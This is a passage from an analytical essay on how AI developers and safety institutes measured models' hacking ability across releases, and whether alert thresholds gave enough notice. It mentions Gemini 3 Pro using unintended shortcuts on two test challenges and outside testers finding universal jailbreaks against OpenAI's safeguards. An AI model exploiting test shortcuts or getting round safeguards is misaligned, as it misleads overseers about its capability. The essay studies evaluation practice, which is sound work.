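The gain also came from the easier tasks. No model, including o1, solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. But o1 kept solving more tasks as the message limit rose, even after the other models had levelled off, so the maximum of 100 messages may have held it back more than the others.

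o1 did less well on UK AISI's hacking tasks, solving 79% of the non-expert tasks against 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. At apprentice level, the institutes gave its score as 46% in their summary but 36% in their detailed results. They counted 13 tasks at this level, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%. o1 also scored 36% for finding vulnerabilities at apprentice level, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

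The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but the trouble persisted on some tasks. In one group of tasks, where the model had to notice when a tool was faulty and correct for it, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. With 10,000 attempts, chance cannot explain the difference. Across all 14 groups of short autonomy tasks, o1 averaged 55% and o1-preview 60%. Without the faulty-tool group, the gap shrinks from five points to less than two.

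| Older and newer model | Test | Older | Newer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October | Non-expert hacking, ten attempts | 82% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October | Apprentice hacking, ten attempts | 29% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October | Cybench, single attempt | 25.3% | 26.5% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October | General reasoning, single attempt | 29% | 47% | 2.2 |
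| o1-preview and early o1 | Cybench, ten attempts | 35% | 45% | 1.5 |
| o1-preview and early o1 | Cybench, single attempt | 25.8% | 34.5% | 1.5 |
| o1-preview and early o1 | Short autonomy tasks, single attempt | 60% | 55% | 0.8 |
| o1-preview and early o1 | Faulty tools, single attempt | 73% | 24% | 0.1 |

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the tests in OpenAI's system card were largely not of o1, and that o1 often appeared to do worse than o1-preview. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results came from the finished model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

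Testing a model at a weak checkpoint distorts the measured jumps both to and from that model. Suppose three successive models can solve 40%, 50% and 60% of a set of tasks, but the developer tests the second at a checkpoint that solves only 42%. The measured jumps are then 2 and 18 points instead of 10 each. The total is right, but a developer that set its margin after measuring the first jump would allow for far too little growth. It would also have released a model 8 points more capable than its test showed. In the condition for a safe margin, those 8 points belong in E, the amount by which the last test understated the model.

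The tests may also have overstated the finished model's hacking ability, because the version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and so may have refused fewer tasks. The difference in scores between o1-preview and this version therefore reflects tool faults and missing safeguards as well as any change in capability, and the published scores are not enough to separate these effects. That would require a new test of the finished model under the same conditions.

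### The same models, tested twice

The institutes also included both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the o1 tests, so comparing the two reports shows how much a score can change when the model stays essentially the same.

| Test | Model | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, single attempt | Upgraded Sonnet | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| Cybench, single attempt | GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% |
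| Apprentice hacking, ten attempts | Upgraded Sonnet | 36% | 46% |
| Machine-learning programs | Upgraded Sonnet | 58% | 49% |
| Machine-learning programs | June Sonnet | 44% | 30% |
| One-hour programming task | Upgraded Sonnet | 20% | 60% |

The machine-learning rows average the eight tasks that have results in both reports. On those tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 14 points higher than its predecessor in the first report and 19 points higher in the second. At apprentice level, the upgraded Sonnet's score rose 10 points between reports, more than its earlier 7-point lead over its predecessor.

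Differences in testing explain some of these changes. For the second report, US AISI increased the attempts at each machine-learning task from five to ten and raised the message limit from 60 to 100. UK AISI used 13 apprentice-level tasks instead of 14. The first report tested a pre-release version of the upgraded Sonnet, and the second tested the public version. The remaining changes may be due to chance. Most of the hacking gains between the two Sonnets are no larger than the changes produced by testing again, so they are not evidence of how fast the models were improving.

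### Apprentice-level tasks from 2023 to 2025

Progress is much clearer over two years. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that models could by then complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time, up from 9% in late 2023. The full version of the report instead starts from "just over 10%" in early 2024. The rise from 9% to 50% is a tenfold increase in the odds of success, or 400 points on CAISI's scale. Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% over the same period, which multiplies the odds by more than 12. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete a hacking task meant for experts with over ten years of experience.

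These figures do not measure changes between adjacent releases, because AISI plotted the best model to date from any developer. The line therefore cannot fall when a new model does worse than an old one. The series also appears to use the average success rate per attempt, whereas the institutes' joint tests counted tasks solved within ten attempts, so the upgraded Sonnet's 36% is not comparable with it. "Apprentice" meant one to three years of professional experience in the joint tests, but less than one year in the Trends Report.

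The upgraded Sonnet solved one more apprentice-level task, which raised its odds of success by a factor of about 1.4. No test of 14 tasks could distinguish a change that small from chance, but seven such gains in a row would multiply the odds roughly tenfold.

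## Google's Gemini models and their alert thresholds

Google DeepMind still bases its safety strategy for the Gemini models on alert thresholds, which it sets below its critical capability levels. According to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This means Google assumes that its margin satisfies J × E × L ≤ M.

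That assumption applies only to models below the alert threshold. Once a model has crossed it, the next one might already be past the capability threshold, so Google has to test each new release directly against the capability threshold.

### From solved challenges to a capability threshold

Google's first capability threshold for hacking is Cyber Uplift Level 1. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches this level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Stelling and colleagues criticised developers for using words like "severe" without measurable conditions. All twelve companies they graded scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

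Google makes the definition more concrete by estimating the cost of attacks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost the attackers. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google uses hacking challenges as a proxy for how much a model would reduce these costs, since a model that can do more of an attacker's work should make an attack cheaper. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and judge whether the model has reached the capability threshold, which is not defined by a fixed number of solved challenges.

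When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google tests it further and, in practice, strengthens its safeguards, but the crossing does not block a release. If Google still cannot exclude that the model has reached the critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" as a precaution and applies safeguards accordingly.

### Hacking scores from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3 Pro

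Phuong and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's first in-house tests in March 2024, testing the Gemini 1.0 models on hacking and on self-proliferation, which resembles the autonomous replication that Anthropic tested for. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Google later based its hacking alerts on a benchmark with different tasks, so the scores of Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 are not comparable with those of later models. By November 2025 Google had retired its other hacking tests because they added little information.

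The newer benchmark has 50 CTF challenges, which Google developed with an outside company. They test reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them: the two simplest, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. Google concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one.

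The hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional, show the clearest progress.

| Model | Hard challenges solved | Attempts at each | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 0 of 12 | 10 to 30 | 40 steps per attempt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 12 | 100 | 40 steps per attempt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 75 | More steps, web search and other added tools |

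Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, so more attempts tend to raise the score. Suppose a model solves each hard challenge once in 200 attempts on average. With 25 attempts at each, it would have a 22% chance of solving none of the 12. With 100 attempts at each, it would solve nearly five on average. The extra attempts alone could explain much of the rise from 0 to 6. Flash and Pro are also different tiers, so this rise is not between adjacent releases.

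The jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. If the newer model solved all six that the older one had, their results differed on five challenges. Two equally good models would have a one in 16 chance of all five favouring the same model. Google DeepMind cautioned that Gemini 3 Pro had benefited from more attempts, longer step limits and better tools than earlier models. The number of attempts can't explain its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the older model had 100 attempts and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. The tools might explain it, because only Gemini 3 Pro could search the web or use a program for reading long files, and Google did not retest the older model with them.

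Gemini 3 Pro also used unintended shortcuts in two of the eleven challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved. Without those two, the score falls from 11 of 12 to 9 of 12, and the odds ratio falls from 11 to 3.

Google chose to measure its newest models as well as it could, even if that made their scores harder to compare with those of older models, because older models are further from the capability thresholds. That is sensible for deciding whether to release a model. But setting the margin between an alert threshold and a capability threshold requires an estimate of the largest jump between successive models, and Google's published scores combine improvements in the model with improvements in the test.

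### The alert of 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, also reached it. Google concluded that neither model had reached the capability threshold. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, records the same conclusion for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also records that Google found it below the first level for autonomy.

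The public learned about the tests late. Google DeepMind (2025) published an account of its new hacking benchmark on April 2, 2025. The same day, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, the model was in use and Google still had not published the card (Fortune, 2025). The May 9 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) deferred the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. An alert threshold can give a developer time to prepare, but in those first weeks outsiders had no model card to tell them the result.

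According to Google's later documents, the company kept safeguards against hacking misuse in place as a precaution when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The safeguards included filters on users' requests and training to refuse harmful ones, and internal and external teams tried to get around them. Google also gave later models additional hacking tests because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. It had a harder set of challenges built because it expected the existing ones to become inadequate soon.

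### What changed with the new challenges

The new set has 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack. A model might have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, map what lies behind it and then exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set and none of the 13 in the new one. Google treated the result on the old set as crossing the alert threshold. It called the result on the new set preliminary, but treated it as confirmation that the model was below the capability threshold.

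The score of 0 of 13 is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks on its own. But the capability threshold is about help to human attackers, who can take over where the model gets stuck. A model that completed most stages of every attack but finished none would get the same score. Google did not report partial progress on the new set, so outsiders cannot tell how far Gemini 3 Pro usually got.

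Replacing the challenges also left a gap in the measurements. Only one challenge in the old hard set remains unsolved, and a model scores on the new set only if it completes an entire attack. A successor could improve considerably between those two points without changing either score.

Google changed its framework in the same period. In version 3, from September 2025, it began to assess more directly the additional harm a model might cause in the real world, having previously looked mainly at capability. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "originally" reached an alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro met one "under the updated" framework. It did not say how many challenges a model had to solve in either case, so the threshold may have changed between the two models.

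Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions, but Google placed it below the alert threshold under an updated framework, which the company described as better calibrated to real-world harm. The update may have been an improvement, but it almost certainly affected the result in biology, so Gemini 3 Pro's lower placement is not evidence that it was less capable.

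### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro was released in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind reported that the new model's hacking capabilities had increased and were above the alert threshold but still below the capability threshold. The model card doesn't include a count of solved challenges, so the size of the increase is unknown. Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode, where it did considerably worse after allowing for the extra cost of longer reasoning. Even with a large computing budget, it showed no sign of greater hacking ability in that mode.

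Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September 2026 and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. According to the report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google saw "a significant step up in capability" and could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. Mowshowitz complained that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant, and that Google switched between comparing Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with Gemini 3.8 Flash so that Argon always came out ahead.

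The term "approaching" is awkward here. It is a weaker finding than Google's established category, "cannot rule out being at" the threshold. It also doesn't distinguish the model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had already triggered an alert designed to show that the threshold might be near.

Google's actions suggest that it took the change seriously. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google first offered the model, including a version without hacking safeguards, to selected cyber defenders and strengthened its protections before a wider release. In April 2026, Google had also added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant risks that appear below the critical levels. The Argon report assesses tracked levels for biological and related risks and for loss of control, but its cybersecurity chapter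 assesses only the critical level. Google therefore had no second threshold to mark further progress in hacking, where every flagship since 2025 had passed the alert threshold.

### How much notice the lines gave

| Release | Google's finding on hacking | Notice from the alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Alert threshold reached, capability threshold not reached | First warning, more than one release ahead |
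| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | The same | None beyond the 2025 alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | The same, with greater capability | None beyond the 2025 alert |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Could not rule out that the model was approaching the capability threshold | None beyond the 2025 alert, three releases earlier |

For hacking, the line gave about a year and a half of notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or above the line with 6 hard challenges solved, and Gemini 3 Pro was still below the threshold with 11. If Google kept the line and the threshold in place, the gap between them was therefore more than 5 challenges. That minimum is uncertain because Google revised its framework between the two models.

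The biological alert threshold provided less advance warning. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it in 2025, Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold, which would have meant no advance warning at all. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold.

Something similar may have happened in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the biological alert threshold in February, and by October Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the capability threshold. If Argon had crossed only the alert threshold, that threshold worked as intended. If it had also reached the capability threshold, it had passed both since the last Pro model, and only tests of the smaller Flash models released in between could have given warning.

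Outsiders cannot check the assumption behind these alert thresholds. To work out the unpublished buffer, they would need to know the score at which Google sets each alert, the score or saving in attackers' costs that corresponds to the capability threshold, and how much Google expects capability to grow between tests. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card mentions testing at "a fixed cadence" but does not give the interval. It also places the model below the alert threshold for AI research without giving that threshold's value.

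The interval between releases has also become much shorter. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and cybersecurity, about four weeks after Argon, so a warning one release ahead would have left about four weeks to prepare. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), outside evaluators tested Carbon without safeguards. It scored 88.2% on finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on determining whether attackers could exploit them. It scored 71% on repairing vulnerabilities, against 68% for Argon on what appears to be the same test, but that test measures defence and is little guide to the jump in attacking ability. Google initially limited Carbon to a group of cyber defenders. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, whose latest entry dates from November 5, has a card for Argon but none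 for Carbon.

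## Hacking tests from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, in November. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 8.6 in those three months. UK AISI's apprentice-level scores rose tenfold over two years, although AISI appears to count single attempts and OpenAI counts repeated ones.

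OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 is a general model, and GPT-5-Codex, its programming version, scored 50%. Expressed as odds, the score rose by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex and by a further factor of 3.2 from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

GPT-5 was also a low starting point. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that o3, its reasoning model from April 2025, had the highest score on professional CTF tasks. Measuring from o3 would make the rise slightly smaller and the period about four months longer.

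### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched one test to each skill, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025).

The CTF tasks come from public competitions and cover areas such as web applications, reverse engineering and cryptography. In August 2025 the set contained more than 100 tasks at high-school, collegiate and professional level. From November OpenAI reported only the professional ones and did not state how many there were. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, because even with just 30 tasks the 95% Wilson intervals would not overlap. They would be about 14% to 44% for GPT-5 and 59% to 88% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

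OpenAI runs each task 16 times and uses the results to estimate the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@12. By the standard formula, a model that solves a task once in 16 runs gets 75% credit for it, and one that solves it twice gets 95%. The score therefore measures whether a model can ever solve a task and barely reflects how reliably it does so.

This scoring also magnifies small gains. If every task were equally hard and each attempt succeeded with probability p, pass@12 would be 1 − (1 − p)¹². A score of 27% (GPT-5) would then correspond to a 2.6% success rate per attempt, 50% (GPT-5-Codex) to 5.6%, and 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) to 11.2%. Under these simplified assumptions, the success rate per attempt roughly doubled twice in three months, which is fast, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would still have failed almost nine attempts in ten.

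CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, of which OpenAI could run 34. The model gets a general goal but no source code or description of the vulnerability. To measure consistency, OpenAI scores single attempts (pass@1), because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. OpenAI's experts consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward. A model that is very good at attacking web applications may still be weak against operating systems.

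OpenAI's cyber range tests models on whole attacks against simulated networks. It had two scenarios in April 2025, five in August and 15 by February 2026. In August OpenAI ran 30 trials of each scenario and used pass@12. From November a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. No defenders try to stop the model, and the networks contain less irrelevant material than real ones, which makes the right path easier to find.

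A pass on the range can depend on luck. ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 model that operates a computer for its user, at first failed all 16 trials of the simplest scenario, then succeeded in one of 30 when OpenAI retested it. A model with a true success rate of one in 30 would pass a 16-trial test, which requires only one success, about 42% of the time.

### The scores, release by release

The range results in the table come from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. The "early" scenarios are the four that OpenAI used in both August and November 2025.

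| Model | Professional CTFs | CVE-Bench | Early range scenarios passed | Full range, 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Slightly above GPT-5 | Not yet in use | 0 of 4 | Not run |
| ChatGPT agent | Below o3 | Not yet in use | 1 of 4 | Not run |
| GPT-5 | 27% | Not yet in use | 0 of 4 | Not run |
| GPT-5-Codex | 50% | Below 80% | 2 of 4 | Not run |
| GPT-5.1 | Below 76% | Below 80% | 1 of 4 | Not run |
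| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | 80% | 4 of 4 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Below GPT-5.2-Codex | Below 87% | 4 of 4 | 7 of the 11 run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Highest so far | 87% | 4 of 4 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 4 of 4 | 12 of 15 |

After GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gains on the CTF tasks and CVE-Bench were small. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2-Codex led OpenAI's models on both, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a close second on CVE-Bench. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, the CTF score did not change materially, and the CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that is a rise from about 89 successes in 102 to about 92. If the two models were equally good and the attempts independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

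Scores rose more clearly on the cyber range, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, a 3.5-fold increase in the odds of passing. The newer model passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex gained.

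The remaining three scenarios were new successes for OpenAI's models, and the transcripts are stronger evidence of improvement than the count. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them specific technical details about a program, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. In another, it kept an attack going over an unreliable connection, which no earlier model had managed. These results suggest a real gain in long, uncertain tasks, but 15 scenarios are too few to show how large it is.

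Some details of the range results are unreliable. OpenAI's combined score of 47% for GPT-5.2 counts four scenarios that OpenAI did not run as failures. The model passed 64% of the 11 it did run. OpenAI's text also names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the only earlier model to pass a scenario called Leaked Token, but its table shows GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The published totals agree with the table. OpenAI fixed an unintended weakness in that scenario before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, so the newer model's failure may reflect a harder test.

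### How much of the rise came from the setup

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several context windows. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and hacking tasks fill it quickly because commands return long logs. A process OpenAI calls compaction lets the model continue in a new window without losing track of its work. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten windows in these tests and said that its improved ability to handle long tasks was a primary cause of the higher scores.

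The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own challenges, without making full use of compaction, and found no gain over GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, for a total of 26 out of 41. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1, for a total of 29. OpenAI's CTF score nearly tripled over the same period.

Compaction is the obvious explanation, but later models could also have been trained on published solutions to OpenAI's CTF tasks, which are public. Irregular, by contrast, uses its own suite. Running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on OpenAI's tasks with a single context window would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI did not publish such a run.

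OpenAI found that GPT-5 was no better than o3 at CTF tasks and could not complete any range scenario without hints. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, found that GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. It described GPT-5 as smarter than earlier models but unreliable, because it sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to act on it. OpenAI's tests showed the gain at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while Irregular's showed it earlier, at GPT-5.

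A third group of testers found an even larger gain at GPT-5. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) put the model into their company's automated system for finding security flaws, which gives it specialised tools and a coordinating program. The pass rate on their internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the system broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. XBOW sells this system. The baseline was a combination of Anthropic and Google models, so the result does not measure the gain from o3 to GPT-5. It still suggests that GPT-5 could do considerably more than its 27% score implied. OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds.

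GPT-5-thinking-mini, the smaller version of GPT-5, did better on the range than the full model. OpenAI attributed this to the full model's shorter runs. It later told Axios that the recent rise came particularly from models working longer on their own (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

Specialisation in programming probably explains less of the improvement. GPT-5-Codex did far better than GPT-5, but on Irregular's later tests the general-purpose GPT-5.2 matched or beat GPT-5.2-Codex in every category. On network attacks, GPT-5.2 scored 100% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68%.

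I therefore treat the factor of 8.6 as an increase in what OpenAI's models and tools could do together, and as a poor estimate of how much the underlying model improved. The combined figure is the relevant one for judging whether a release is safe, because customers got compaction too. A margin should have covered part of the jump with an allowance for elicitation (E and L in the condition for a safe margin), because GPT-5 scored low in a setup that others could improve.

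### When OpenAI applied the High rating

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary for the rating but not sufficient.

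GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's High rating mainly because it was inconsistent. It scored 80% on CVE-Bench but made mistakes on vulnerabilities that OpenAI's experts found fairly simple, and OpenAI argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes rules out large-scale attacks. The model also failed the most sophisticated range scenario. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against the High rating but asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards and better elicitation by outside testers. OpenAI also withheld the rating from GPT-5.2-Codex, and later explained that the model lacked the necessary operational consistency.

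GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model to pass OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on all three tests. These are warning levels whose values OpenAI has not published. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could not rule it out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

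If consistency on CVE-Bench separated the last two models, the threshold was somewhere between 87% and 90%. A score of 92 in 102 is consistent with a true rate from about 83% to 95%, so the test could not reliably place either model above or below such a threshold. The cyber range may have separated them instead, since the models differed most there.

Irregular's results provide little evidence of a large change in capability. Its *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The new model scored 86% on network attacks (GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68%), 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (75%), and 53% on evading detection (52%). Irregular ran the older models in a different agent program, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the longer scenarios in a separate benchmark, CyScenarioBench, where it repeatedly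 lost track of the task between stages. These findings do not contradict OpenAI's precaution, because OpenAI was asking whether it could rule out High capability, and failure on one hard benchmark is weaker evidence against High capability when other tests show whole attacks succeeding.

The rating brought stricter monitoring and identity checks for people who frequently used the riskiest functions. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours probing the safeguards and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard across many requests. OpenAI judged its other layers of protection sufficient to proceed. A month later it extended the approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

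### Planning for High without a numerical margin

On December 10, 2025, between the releases of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. This committed OpenAI to test each new model for High capability and to prepare the safeguards before knowing the result. Not every new model received the rating; GPT-5.2-Codex did not.

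A numerical margin needs an estimate of J, the largest jump between tests. Any estimate made before the jump OpenAI had just recorded would have been far too low. OpenAI's new rule needs no estimate because it assumes that the next jump could always be large enough to cross the threshold. Safeguards may therefore be ready before anyone needs them, but that seems a minor drawback here because GPT-5.3-Codex appeared eight weeks after the announcement. It also came 11 weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, less than the three months that Anthropic's first policy allowed between tests.

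The rule does not deal with E and L. It depends on a test that brings out most of what the new model can do, and GPT-5's results are a reason to doubt that a test will. It also does not cover how OpenAI should handle a dangerous model during training or internal use, before testing is complete.

The planning also covered only the High threshold, and did not put in place everything needed for Critical, the level above it. Critical capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, six months after the first High rating, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements.

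### Saturated tests

OpenAI retired parts of its CTF test as they became too easy for newer models. In July 2025 it removed trivial tasks and added more recent ones, and in November it stopped reporting the high-school and collegiate levels. It kept the professional tasks, CVE-Bench and the cyber range for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, and added new tests for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, which left the test little room to measure another jump. Even if a later model succeeded in all 102 attempts, the result could establish only about a threefold gain in the odds of success. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the CTF tasks was almost three times as large.

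## Hacking tests from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days later, on April 7. Mythos Preview is not strictly the successor to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic continued the Opus line with versions 4.7 and 4.8. But each was Anthropic's most capable model when it appeared, so comparing them shows how far the scores of a developer's best model can move between tests.

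Anthropic had no capability threshold for hacking for either model to cross. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named hacking as a possible risk but left the threshold undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source maintainers access to the model to secure their own software. Anthropic therefore relied on judgement to restrict the model after the largest jump in hacking ability it had recorded, as it had no preset warning level or safety margin.

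### Anthropic's tests

Scores on Cybench, the oldest test, did not rise between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Cybench is a public set of CTF tasks on which the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in about a quarter of attempts in 2024. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts. Opus 4.6, which had 30 attempts at each task, also scored 1.00, up from 0.89 for Opus 4.5, according to *Section 3*, a third-party transcription of the card's charts. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative.

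Scores on CyberGym still had room to rise. The benchmark contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the model gets a general description of each and one attempt to reproduce it. The score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.4. Sampling error on the 16-point difference is about three points either way, but there is more uncertainty about the older model's score. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 put Opus 4.6 at 74%. Using that score, the gain is 9 points and the odds ratio is 1.7. If a better test setup raised the older model's score, it might have raised Mythos Preview's as well, so these smaller estimates could be too low.

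The gap was far wider when the models had to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software. The test grew out of work on the Firefox browser that *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described in March. Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity, but it succeeded in exploiting flaws only twice in several hundred attempts.

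Anthropic turned this into a fixed test for Mythos Preview. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and made five attempts from each group, 250 in all. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine, without the outer layers of protection that a real browser has. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control, together 84% of the attempts. *Firefox 147*, another page of the transcription, gives the same percentage and puts Opus 4.6 at 15.2%, nearly all of it partial control.

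Almost every successful run among the 250 attempts used the same two vulnerabilities, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, against 7.6% for Opus 4.6, but its rate of full control fell from 72% to 4.4%, or about 11 in 250 attempts. The figure of 181 mostly measures how reliably the model could exploit two particular bugs, so it would be a poor guide to how often the model can take full control of software in general.

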